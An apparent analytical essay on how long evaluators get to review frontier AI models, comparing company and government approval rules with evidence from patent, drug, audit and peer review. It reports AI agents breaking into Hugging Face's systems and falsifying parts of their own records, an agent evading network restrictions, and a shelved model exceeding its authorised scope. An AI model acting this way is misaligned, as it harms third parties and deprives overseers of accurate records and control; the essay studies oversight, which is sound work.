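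Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access before a model is finished. Until recently, they often tested the final checkpoint shortly before release. Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught the incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some of the most serious risks come from models that a company is still training or using internally, and others depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which an evaluator can't assess by testing the model alone. Apollo has a commercial interest in this argument, since it was already working towards a place inside AI companies. But its point about timing holds regardless, because a review of twenty business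 days before release would not undo harm caused during development.

The agreements that OpenAI signed in November 2026 with Apollo and three other firms allow much more time. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. They will examine, in two stages, whether training rewarded models for undermining their developers and whether OpenAI would notice if a model tried. thezvi welcomes the arrangement but considers it well short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. The four months are not directly comparable with the windows in the table, because Apollo will be studying training and internal use rather than checking one model before its launch.

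### Two days that became six

The investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows what a review can gain from extra time. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but stayed for six. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) includes a dated account of how their understanding changed. Their main evidence was transcripts of individual AI agents' actions and reasoning, and messages the agents had sent each other.

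| Days at OpenAI | Transcripts available | What the visit added or corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July, as planned | about 80 at first, then about 285 | A first draft without confident conclusions, partly because the team did not know how complete the data were |
| 5–6 August | about 285 | Approximate times for the agents' actions, a better account of their reasoning, and evidence that most of the relevant activity was missing from the data |
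| 15–16 August | about 1,300 | Nearly complete data, a fuller sequence of events, and the discovery that agents had falsified small parts of their own records |

The team received the full collection of messages, about 1.2 million entries, only late on the last planned day. METR warned in its first draft that it had had very little time to work with the messages.

On the second visit, the team searched the transcripts for the agents that had written 15 messages about the attack, but found the author in only three cases. OpenAI repeated the analysis with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity. After the third visit, METR could match 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in its data, although in six cases it did not find the exact action. The team also learned on the third visit that a word used throughout the messages, which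 it had taken for a phase of a project, was an agent's name.

If the investigation had ended on schedule, METR's report would have been based on less than a third of the relevant activity and would have lacked one of its main findings. Readers would have had some warning, since both early drafts described gaps in the data. In early August, METR told OpenAI it was willing to publish using the existing data if it could state those limits clearly. OpenAI at first accepted, because collecting everything would take much longer, but it later assembled the larger set and invited the team back.

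The team got the extra days and the extra data together, so we can't tell from this case how much each contributed. Four more days with the original 80 transcripts might have added little. But the schedule mattered because the team learned what else to ask for only by working with the smaller set, and OpenAI then needed time to find and assemble the larger one. Outside evaluators may face the same problem before a release, although this investigation followed an incident and had no launch date to meet.

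METR's experience also bears on OpenAI's argument about automation. The transcripts were so long that the team relied on AI agents to read most of them, and METR thought it could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without the agents. But the agents' work had to be checked, and they made mistakes that the researchers did not notice for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. The agents also wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to follow and failed to highlight what mattered most. METR believed that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

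The amount of work a team can do in a day also varies widely. On the first visit, OpenAI let the investigators process 40 million tokens (pieces of text about as long as a short word) per minute. It raised the limit to 180 million for the second visit and 400 million for the third. Over the six days, the team used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free. Few evaluators sharing a capped connection in the week before a launch could work at that rate.

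Even with six days, METR did not have time to inspect several results carefully, and it flagged them as such. It also could not confirm some details because it wrote those passages after leaving OpenAI's offices, where the data were.

### Errors that surface after publication

Short windows could also affect the accuracy of the published text. Anthropic released the system card for Mythos Preview, which runs to more than 240 pages, on 7 April 2026 and made four changes the next day. It fixed two misspelt model names and a confusing label for a capability index, and removed a quotation from Opus 4.6 that it had attributed to Mythos Preview. It also corrected its account, in two sections, of the findings of Eleos AI Research, an outside group that had assessed the model's possible welfare. Anthropic had not used the latest version of the group's report.

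Three days after publication, Anthropic also revised the alignment risk update. The original text gave the impression that specialists had tried to defeat an entire system for monitoring the model during training, but they had tested only one key component. Anthropic corrected the description and clarified which data the test had used. The error was more serious than a misspelt name because a reader who relied on the original wording would have had too much confidence in a safeguard.

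None of these corrections changed Anthropic's overall judgment of the risk. The changelogs also don't give the causes of the errors. The outdated findings from Eleos look like a problem of timing, because two organisations were revising connected texts close to the same launch. But an author can misattribute a quotation even with months to check it, and any 240-page document is likely to contain mistakes. The quick corrections could mean that one more day of checking would have caught the errors, or that they were found only because publication brought many new readers.

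Apollo stated that it lacked the time for new experiments, and Anthropic stated that its 24-hour window narrowed what reviewers looked for, but none of the cases here proves that haste let a particular flaw through. Proving that would require comparing similar reviews that differed only in length. Developers have published no such comparison, and the disclosed windows are too few, and the models and evaluators too different, to provide one.

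## What happens to a model's release if a reviewer says nothing?

When a reviewer of a frontier model runs out of time, the release usually goes ahead, in most cases because the developer never needed the reviewer's consent. Rarely is the reason that the developer counts silence as approval. No published company rule that treats silence as approval has turned up so far, nor has a news report of an unpublished one.

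Under silent approval, the company has grounds to claim that a silent reviewer agreed, but it has none if the review carries no veto. If the company requires an executive's explicit approval, the release cannot go ahead until the executive approves it, whatever the outside reviewers do.

These arrangements can look the same from outside, because in each case a model is released after a review. People can easily mistake a review without a veto for an endorsement. An executive's explicit approval can also reassure people too much, since the executive may sign a report that half of its specialist reviewers never opened. In the earlier calculation, requiring this approval guarantees one signature but does not raise *a*, the chance that any other reviewer examines the report.

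The main government and company rules differ in who reviews, by when, what follows from silence, and who can stop the release.

| Rule | Who reviews | By when | If the reviewer doesn't answer | Who can stop the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies, if the developer offers them the model | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Not stated, but the developer needs no permission | The developer |
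| EU code of practice | The EU's AI Office receives a report | By the time the model goes on the market | The release goes ahead | The developer; the European Commission can act later |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | No reviewer; the developer publishes documents | In California, at or before release | Does not apply | The developer |
| White House accord | An external auditor and a board committee | Not tied to a release | No public rule | No public rule |
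| Anthropic: risk report | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | No fixed period | The report stays unapproved | Those two executives |
| Anthropic: risk report that leans on marginal risk | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust as well | No fixed period | The report stays unapproved | The executives, the board or the Trust |
| Anthropic: external review | Outside experts | 30 days from receipt | No stated effect on a release | Not the outside experts |
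| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | The Safety Advisory Group advises and the leadership decides | Before deployment | No published rule for the group; the leadership must still decide | The leadership or the board's safety committee |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | A corporate governance body, for models with certain dangerous abilities | Before general release | The release waits | That body |

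### Thirty days for the US government

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It concerns models with advanced hacking abilities. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, with the help of classified tests. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose together which partners get early access.

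Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer two days of access and still comply with the wording. Earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days. According to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026), the cut was a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation. The period ends when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does.

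The order has no rule for what happens if the government does not respond within the 30 days. Legally it hardly needs one, because its text rules out any reading that would create a mandatory licence, permit or "preclearance" for a new model. The developer can release the model after the 30 days, just as it could have without offering access. This differs from deemed approval in other industries, where an applicant needs permission and gets it by law if the agency misses its deadline.

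The details are in a separate framework, which the agencies had 60 days to design. A White House official announced on 3 August that it was complete, but the White House would not disclose its contents or when companies would start using it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The next day, officials went over it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). Only companies that take part will get the details, according to three people familiar with the discussions (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

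The framework may well contain a rule about what happens when the government doesn't answer in time, but only the participating companies and the government would know. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported the same on 13 October. Conner also considered it unclear which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters to UK AISI, which has lost early access to some American models.

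### Waiting for a green light

In practice, developers may not feel free to treat the government's silence as harmless. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 openly two weeks later, but at the government's request it offered only a limited preview to partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. On 8 July, news broke that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) sets out this sequence and argues that the programme is "voluntary" in name only.

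OpenAI held the wider launch for those 12 days, until the government said yes, as it would have under a rule of explicit approval. The order did not require it to wait. If companies expect the same with every new model, a reviewer's silence delays the release, whereas under silent approval the release could go ahead once the deadline passed.

The Center for American Progress is a progressive think tank and a critic of the administration. Conner wrote both its article and the one from October, so they don't count as separate opinions. But a similar judgment came from the political right. A commentator in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had predicted when Trump signed the order that it would create a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime", and saw the GPT-5.6 episode as confirmation.

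One request to one company is still weak evidence for a licensing system. OpenAI may have agreed partly because it shared the government's concerns. The agencies hadn't finished the framework at the time, so its terms may differ from what happened in June and July.

A developer that hears nothing for 30 days also can't be confident that the government has no objection, whereas under deemed approval it would at least have a permit. The action against Anthropic came after the models were already public. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised it as arbitrary, because officials apparently acted on a report from Amazon of a jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards) and not on formal tests or agreed thresholds.

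Some lawyers doubt that the government could require prior approval. A commentary in Just Security argued that a mandatory permit scheme would need a basis in an existing law or a new act of Congress, and that courts would quickly block one that had neither. An essay on the blog of the Harvard Law Review found export rules an awkward fit for the action against Anthropic, partly because the administration had itself withdrawn a rule that would have created an export category for model weights. These arguments might win in court, but a company planning to launch next week has an obvious reason to wait for the government to respond instead of suing.

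### Filing a report without waiting for an answer

The main laws on frontier models require documents from developers but allow a model to be released before anyone has read them. Developers that have signed the EU's code of practice must give the EU's AI Office a report on a new model's risks by the time they put it on the market. In some circumstances they can file an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later, which may be after the launch. Under the code, the developer itself decides whether the risks are acceptable and may proceed only if they are. Even if the European Commission says nothing at launch, it can later demand that the developer restrict or withdraw the model.

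California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish a report before or when they release a new frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks and the role of outside evaluators in that assessment. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety rules and report serious incidents to the state. Neither law gives an agency a decision to make before release, so an agency's silence can't count as approval.

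These laws do set a deadline for writing the report. A company that releases a model in California without the report breaks the law, so the report must be ready by the launch date. But the company complies even if no one outside it has checked the report's reasoning.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026, a voluntary agreement on internal controls signed by six companies including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, adds an outside check that isn't tied to a model's launch. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists some dates the companies agreed on in December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review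 compliance.

The announced steps do not give the auditor or the committee the power to delay a model's release. Monitoring safety and reviewing compliance are also different jobs from approving a release. For example, an auditor could find that a company had followed its procedures perfectly, even if the auditor would not have launched the model.

### Anthropic's executives and outside reviewers

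Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* describes in some detail who approves a risk report. Under version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, the company's specialists draft the report and ask colleagues, and usually trusted outsiders, to look for weak methods and gaps in the analysis. The report and the comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release.

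Both executives must explicitly approve the report, so silence from either one leaves it unapproved. Normally nobody else has to respond. Anthropic sets no deadline for internal comments and no minimum number. A specialist's silence doesn't count as approval, but it doesn't delay the report either. The safeguard therefore depends on the two executives noticing who hasn't commented and caring about it.

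The executives inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only after approving the report. However, both bodies must approve any decision that relies on marginal risk, and the policy sets no deadline after which their silence would count as consent.

Approving a risk report is also separate from approving a model. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months and can release models in between. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves the relevant release decisions. If a new public model is significantly more capable than any whose risks Anthropic has already analysed publicly, the company must publish an analysis of the new model's risks. The policy doesn't require outside review of that analysis.

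Anthropic sends the risk report to outside reviewers within a week of submitting it to the board and the Trust. The executives have already given their approval by then, so the reviewers are commenting on a decision that has been made. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 calendar days of receiving the report, which is about the same as the 20 business days in the EU's code and much longer than most outside testers have had with a model. It intends to move towards finishing the external review before the board and the Trust consider the report, and may require this later.

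The timetable makes it hard for these comments to affect even the published text. A risk report describes the situation on a chosen date, which can be at most 30 days before publication. Anthropic can hardly finish the report before that date, so a reviewer who takes the full 30 days will probably finish around or after publication.

Reviewers have some influence. They can publish anything except confidential information, including criticism of how Anthropic treated them during the review. Anthropic aims to choose reviewers who have reasons to be candid, and it excludes organisations with a financial interest in the company. The public should hear about it if a reviewer disagrees, but hears nothing if a reviewer misses the deadline, and the policy has no rule for what to do next. If the policy required the external review, Anthropic would have failed to complete it, but the policy doesn't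 link that failure to any model's release.

### A default that depends on silence

Anthropic's policy has no clause that counts silence as approval, but silence can decide whether an outside review is compulsory. Anthropic must commission one if a risk report covers a "highly capable" model (roughly, one that could replace the company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress) and the public version is "significantly redacted". A report counts as significantly redacted if the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust judges that the missing information would prevent a reader from assessing Anthropic's conclusions. If none of them makes that judgment, the review is not compulsory under this rule.

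If none of the four makes that judgment, the requirement doesn't apply, whether they compared the two versions carefully and found the cuts harmless or didn't look. This is similar to what happens when the reviewer of a draft says nothing.

As a backstop, Anthropic shares the complete report with at least 200 employees, who can speak up if they think the public version hides too much. The Trust can also ask for an outside review of any risk report. But having 200 readers may offer less protection than it seems to if each assumes that somebody else has compared the two documents. Anthropic could remove this doubt with little effort by requiring one named person to state in writing that they have compared them.

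### When Anthropic's own deadlines were too tight

Anthropic's policy once required evaluations every three months. In October 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished the most recent set three days late, and said the delay had let its teams get better at drawing out the model's abilities. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation", explaining that the shorter interval had made teams prioritize frequent tests over more thorough tests and better methods.

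Anthropic's explanation that the extra days were well spent is plausible, and the company backed it with a lasting change to the rule. Still, a company that misses its own deadline has a reason to say this. In July 2026 Anthropic loosened another deadline. Risk reports previously had to be current on the day of publication. They may now describe the situation up to 30 days earlier, which spares staff from adding recent developments at short notice.

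Anthropic's late evaluations show that a developer can miss a voluntary deadline, finish the work and report the lapse later. Taking the extra time was probably better for the quality of the tests than stopping on day 90 with whatever the teams had, but it only works if the decision that depends on the tests can wait too.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the Safety Advisory Group only advises the company's leadership. No published rule treats an unfinished review as approval. But leaders who can reject the group's advice could presumably also release a model without it, so the group's silence gives the public little protection. OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework in August 2026, which may change these roles.

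The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework comes closer to requiring explicit approval for every release. If a model reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels, staff must write a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to release. General release can go ahead only after a corporate governance body has judged the safety case adequate, so the body's silence would hold up the release. The rule doesn't apply to models below those levels, so a model whose capabilities were underestimated could be released without this approval.

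The people who give these approvals all work for the company or sit on its board, and they know the launch date. None of the three companies gives an outside evaluator a veto, so the lack of an opinion from Apollo Research on Claude Opus 4.6 could not delay the launch.

The published rules also leave out most of the everyday work. A team leader might circulate a draft chapter of a system card with the message "I'll assume you're happy unless I hear from you by Thursday". This would be silent approval, and no company would need to mention it in a safety framework. The lack of a published rule is therefore good evidence about official policy but poor evidence about how staff approve drafts in the last week before a launch.

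### Are reports more candid if they can't block a release?

Holden Karnofsky argues that giving a safety review the power to stop a release can make the review less honest. He helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023 and later joined Anthropic to work on the company's policy.

Karnofsky's argument concerns the version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026. Under that version, a model that crossed a capability threshold needed specified safeguards, and many readers thought Anthropic had promised to pause if it didn't have them. The company's leaders thought models might well cross the highest thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect such models from theft by state-backed hackers in that time without stopping development, or nearly stopping it, perhaps for years.

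Anyone assessing a model's risk under those rules would have known that an unwelcome answer could halt the company. Karnofsky thinks this would have put constant pressure on staff to argue that the model was below the threshold or that the safeguards were good enough. Under the new rules, a risk report describes the risk, whatever it is, and the executives then explain why they think the benefits justify it. Since no conclusion automatically stops the company, he expects authors to find it easier to be honest.

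Anthropic's history is some evidence against a strong version of this argument. In May 2025, under the old rules, the company introduced stricter safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that a model's risk was low. It accepted this conclusion even though the safeguards took a lot of work and sometimes blocked legitimate customers. That may be because the safeguards were achievable, and Karnofsky thinks rules like these work best when their demands are ambitious but achievable. His argument is much stronger when a finding would delay the company by years.

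Critics of the change objected that the promise to stop was the policy's main point. A candid report of a serious danger doesn't protect anyone if the company releases the model anyway. They also questioned whether a promise that the company can rewrite when it becomes hard to keep was ever a commitment. Karnofsky replies that he never expected such policies to produce a long voluntary pause, and that a company that stopped alone would mostly help its competitors. He concedes that the new text does little to ensure good reports, and hopes that the quality of Anthropic's first ones will put pressure on other companies. He works for Anthropic, whose obligations the change reduced, which is a reason to look for evidence beyond his word.

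The two sides disagree about how likely a report's author is to admit a serious flaw they know about (*c*) and how likely that admission is to stop the release (*b*). The flaw then stops the release with probability *c*·*b*. With an automatic block, *b* is 1, but fear of the consequences might lower *c* to, say, 0.4. Without the block, *c* might rise to 0.9. In that case, the system without the block stops more flawed releases only if executives act on more than about 44% of the admissions (0.4 ÷ 0.9).

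These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured either probability. Karnofsky's argument is mostly about *c* and the objection is mostly about *b*, so each could be right about the probability it addresses. Removing the block also has a benefit that *c*·*b* leaves out. In this example, regulators and the public learn of the flaw 90% of the time instead of 40%, and they may be able to act even if the company doesn't. However, Anthropic's risk reports follow their own schedule, so an admission may come months after the release it should have stopped.

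Reports can influence a company even without a veto. According to Karnofsky, after Anthropic published an account of its 2025 safeguards, staff who wanted to weaken one often heard that they would have to explain the change in the next update. This is an insider's impression, but it describes a real deterrent, which works only if somebody reads the update and objects.

### The model that OpenAI shelved

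Bad findings sometimes stop a release. On 28 September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. The company did so because the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do in internal tests. As far as is publicly known, no outside reviewer with a veto was involved.

The circumstances were unusual. OpenAI had been under scrutiny since the Hugging Face attack in July, and in the same month as the decision it paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around network restrictions. Another model acting outside its permitted scope could have seriously harmed the company. It is also not public who made the decision, or whether the Safety Advisory Group formally recommended it, so the case can't show how much weight the group's advice usually carries.

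Tests showed the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra, whereas the warning about the sycophantic GPT-4o update of 2025 had been only an impression that OpenAI's measurements didn't support. If the Astra tests had still been running when the launch was due, OpenAI's leadership would have had no such result to act on, and the company's published rules don't make clear whether it would have delayed the release.

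## Does time pressure make checks worse?

Studies in other fields have compared reviews that had more time with reviews that had less, in settings where nothing went ahead until the reviewer approved it. They are mostly about *d*, the chance that a reviewer who examines a case finds the flaw in time. The largest, on US patents, suggests that examiners who get fewer hours per application let more weak ones through. In an experiment with journal referees, however, those given a much shorter deadline wrote reports that were about as good as before. Both results can be right, because a deadline can reduce the time a reviewer spends working, or only the time a paper spends waiting to be reviewed.

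### Patent examiners with fewer hours

A patent examiner searches earlier patents and publications, called "prior art", to decide whether an invention is new and whether it would have been obvious to a skilled person in the field. The US Patent and Trademark Office sets how many hours an examiner should spend on each application, and each promotion cuts that number by roughly 10% to 15%. Promoted examiners don't get easier applications, since supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical group.

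Frakes and Wasserman, in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used these promotions to measure the effect of the lost hours. They followed about 9,000 examiners through more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012. They compared each examiner's decisions before and after a promotion, so the result can't come from lenient examiners rising to the higher grades.

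The table gives the hours for one of the most complex fields and one of the simplest, and the change in the grant rate across all fields.

| Pay grade | Hours, artificial intelligence | Hours, compound tools | Grant rate compared with GS-7 | Same, adjusted for years of experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | 19.7 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 17.3 | +3.8 points | +2.6 points |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 15.3 | +7.7 points | +3.3 points |
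| GS-12 | 31.6 | 13.8 | +11.5 points | +4.9 points |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 12.0 | +14.8 points | +6.6 points |
| GS-13, may sign some decisions alone | 25.3 | 11.0 | +16.8 points | +8.4 points |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | 10.2 | +18.6 points | +10.3 points |

Over the whole period the office granted 68% of applications, so a rise of 10 to 19 points is large. Grant rates rose with these promotions in all 37 technology fields the researchers examined.

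Experienced examiners might grant more patents because they have become better at recognising good inventions, so a higher grant rate alone doesn't show that their work is worse. The researchers therefore looked at how examiners spent their time. An examiner can reject an application as not new by finding a single earlier document that covers the invention. Rejecting it as obvious takes much longer, because the examiner must usually combine several documents and explain why a skilled person would have done the same. Obviousness accounted for 45% of rejections on average, and its share fell by about 5 percentage points between GS-7 and GS-14.

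Examiners also seem to have searched less. In granted patents, the share of cited prior art that came from the examiner rather than the applicant fell by 5 percentage points, compared with an average of 55%. Adjusting for experience reduced the fall to 2 points. Frakes and Wasserman call this measure crude.

The best evidence that the extra patents were weaker comes from the European and Japanese patent offices, which apply similar standards but spend more on each application. Among about 172,000 US patents whose applicants had also applied to both offices, 44% won approval from both. That share was 7 percentage points lower for patents granted by GS-14 examiners than for those granted by GS-7 examiners. The researchers conclude that the additional patents were more questionable than the average one, but do not claim that they were all invalid.

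The main weakness is that a promotion may reduce supervision as well as time. At the last two steps in the table, examiners gain the right to sign decisions without a senior colleague. Grant rates also rose at the earlier promotions, which bring no formal change in supervision, but senior colleagues may still have started to check less closely. Frakes and Wasserman think lost time is the better explanation, partly because the rejections that fell most were the ones that take longest. An examiner who had merely become lazy would have had no particular reason to cut back on those. They also rule out pay as the cause, because regular raises within a grade did not increase the grant rate.

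The researchers found that grant rates tended to fall again in the years after a promotion. For examiners in at least their ninth year at GS-14, the rate was more than 5 percentage points lower than when they first reached the grade. They may have learned to find good grounds for rejection in less time. If so, the damage from reducing review time is partly temporary, although the examiners needed years to recover and were doing much the same job throughout.

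### Why hurried examiners say yes

Frakes and Wasserman expected examiners with less time to err towards granting bad patents, although time pressure could also have led them to refuse some good applications. They expected this because the law presumes that an application meets the requirements, and an examiner who can't set out a reason for rejecting it must grant the patent. Granting takes almost no justification, whereas a rejection must be written up, and if it is weak the applicant will reply, which takes up more of the examiner's time later.

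Patent examination isn't silent approval, because if the examiner does nothing, the application stays pending and the inventor gets no patent. But once the examiner has started, failing to find a problem has the same result as finding that there is none. The earlier formula for explicit approval was based on the same assumption, that a reviewer who reads a report and misses the flaw will sign.

The effect could reverse if applicants had to convince the examiner that their inventions were new. An examiner who ran out of time would not yet be convinced, so more good applications would presumably stall or fail. The patent results are therefore a guide only to reviews in which the reviewer has to come up with the objection.

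### Drugs approved just before a deadline

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new drug before a company can sell it. In the two decades before 1992, its reviews of new drugs had no time limits, and critics complained that it took too long over drugs that it eventually approved. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 set review deadlines and charged drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers. The limits are six months for drugs that meet an urgent medical need and, since 1997, ten months for most others, according to *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012).

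The FDA still had to approve each drug. No law requires the agency to meet its deadline, as KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress More Likely To Have Safety Problems* points out, and a drug whose review runs late stays off the market. But Carpenter and colleagues observe that everyone can see a missed deadline, and that a budget cut can follow quickly. The damage from a poor decision is uncertain, hard to measure and slow to appear. A manager who has to choose between the two risks has an obvious reason to meet the deadline.

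An earlier article by Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs approved shortly before their deadlines had more safety problems after going on sale than other drugs did. FDA staff disputed the data, and Carpenter and his colleagues corrected it, so the original figures are no longer a good guide to the size of any effect.

The 2012 study covered a longer period and used several measures of safety problems, including market withdrawals, severe new warnings and safety alerts. Carpenter and colleagues found that decisions clustered just before the deadlines and that drugs approved at that point later had more of these problems. They tried to compare otherwise similar drugs, and considered the results strong enough to suggest that the deadlines were a cause. They estimated that the additional problems are associated with tens of thousands of hospitalisations, adverse reactions and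 deaths.

The FDA's side disputed this version too. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reported that the data still contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious alternative explanations. After correcting the errors and accounting for those explanations, they found that the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Lanthier and Nardinelli had also signed the FDA's letter against the 2008 article, so they were defending the agency's record, as Carpenter was defending his own.

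The loss of statistical significance doesn't prove that deadlines were harmless. Drugs are rarely withdrawn for safety reasons, and with so few cases a real effect can be hard to distinguish from chance. But a finding that depends on which drugs and adjustments are included is weak evidence.

Even with cleaner data, late and early approvals would be hard to compare, because the FDA doesn't choose at random which drugs it approves just before the deadline. Reviewers may finish early with a drug whose trials gave clear results and need every available week for one whose benefits barely outweigh its risks. The second drug would then be more likely to cause problems later, even if nobody had hurried. Comparing similar drugs helps only if researchers can measure the differences that made one review harder than the other. In a comparison of the years before and after 1992, the effect of the deadlines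 is hard to isolate because the money for extra staff arrived at the same time.

Carpenter and colleagues suggest, based on records of the FDA's expert advisory committees, that deadlines leave too little time for the last stage of a review, when the agency settles the wording of the drug's label and the plan for managing its risks. If so, a hurried agency may be right to approve a drug and still tell doctors too little about how to use it safely. The evidence is only suggestive, but the same problem could affect a frontier model's system card, which staff finish at a similarly late stage.

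### Radiologists and auditors

In a small experiment, Sokolovskaya and colleagues (2015) asked five radiologists to read abdominal scans at their normal speed and at about twice that speed. The radiologists made a major miss in 6 of 60 cases (10%) at normal speed and in 16 of 60 (about 27%) at the faster speed.

These numbers can be compared with the exponential curve from the earlier calculation. If a reviewer misses a fraction *m* of flaws in a given working time, the curve predicts that the same reviewer will miss √*m* in half the time, because

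exp(−*t*/2τ) = √exp(−*t*/τ).

For a miss rate of 10%, the prediction is 32%, not far from the 27% that the radiologists reached. There were only five radiologists, so the match could easily be luck, and one unusually careless reader could have changed the total a good deal. They also knew they were being hurried. The experiment supports the view that experts miss more when their time is halved, but it can't establish how much more.

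Auditors, who check companies' accounts, face comparable pressure from a time budget for each part of the job. Auditing researchers call recording a procedure as complete without having done it "premature sign-off". In the earlier calculation, *s* is the chance of this behaviour. Otley and Pierce (1996) surveyed senior staff at large audit firms in Ireland, and those who found their budgets harder to meet reported more shortcuts of this type.

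Surveys like this one can establish that premature sign-off happens, which is useful because it doesn't appear in the paperwork. They are less good at isolating the effect of the time budget, because auditors who cut corners may blame the budget afterwards, and slow or disorganised auditors may both struggle with the budget and skip steps. Setting deadlines at random avoids both problems.

### Referees with two weeks less

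*What Policies Increase Prosocial Behavior?* (Chetty, Saez and Sándor, 2014) describes an experiment with 1,500 referees, the experts who advise a journal on whether to publish a paper, at the *Journal of Public Economics*. One group had the usual six weeks to send in a report, and another had four. A third group had four weeks and received $100 for meeting the deadline. The fourth had six weeks but was told that the journal would publish how long each referee had taken.

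The shorter deadline reduced the median review time from 48 days to 36, and the payment reduced it by about another eight days. The quality of the reports hardly changed, judging by their length and by how often the editor followed the referee's recommendation. The shorter deadline also didn't noticeably reduce the number of people who agreed to write a report.

This is the strongest evidence that tighter deadlines need not make reviews worse. The researchers assigned deadlines at random, so the harder papers were unlikely to end up in one group, as the harder cases might have among the FDA's last-minute drugs. The reviewers were also experts doing their ordinary work, and refereeing a long technical argument is more like reviewing a safety report than spotting a tumour is.

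The result is limited in what it can show about missed flaws, partly because the measures of quality were coarse. If a hurried referee overlooks a mistake in a proof and recommends publication, and the editor also overlooks it and follows the recommendation, the report counts as good. Hurried referees could therefore have found fewer errors without any drop in measured quality.

Referees who needed more time could also miss the deadline. In the four-week group, the median report arrived after 36 days, more than a week late. An outside evaluator of a frontier model can't take extra time if the developer launches on the planned date.

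### Idle time and working time

A referee's report might take a day or two of work, so for most of the six weeks the paper sits in an inbox until the deadline is close enough to worry about. A nearer deadline makes the referee start sooner. Patents are a more extreme case. An applicant may wait several years for a decision, but Frakes and Wasserman put the examiner's average time on an application at only 19 hours. The office could presumably shorten the wait by a year without making any single examination worse. Promotions, however, cut the hours examiners had for the examination itself.

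The effect of a deadline depends on whether it cuts working time or idle time, either before work starts or between spells of it. Carpenter and colleagues illustrate this with a dean who forbids professors to spend more than 30 minutes marking a paper. The limit makes no difference to a professor who never took more than 15 minutes, but it could matter a great deal to one who used to take an hour.

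In the earlier calculation, *t* was working time. Suppose that a reviewer intends to spend *n* days on a report and has a window of *W* working days. If the reviewer has nothing else to do, then

*t* = min(*n*, *W*).

With *n* = 5 and τ = 10, cutting the window from 30 days to 20 leaves the chance of finding a flaw at 39%. Cutting it from 5 days to 3 lowers the chance from 39% to 26%, so the reviewer misses a third of the flaws they would otherwise have found.

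Reviewers have other work to do, so the number of working days in a review window is only an upper limit on the time they can spend on the report. If meetings already fill four days of a five-day window, the reviewer has one day for the report, however long it ought to take.

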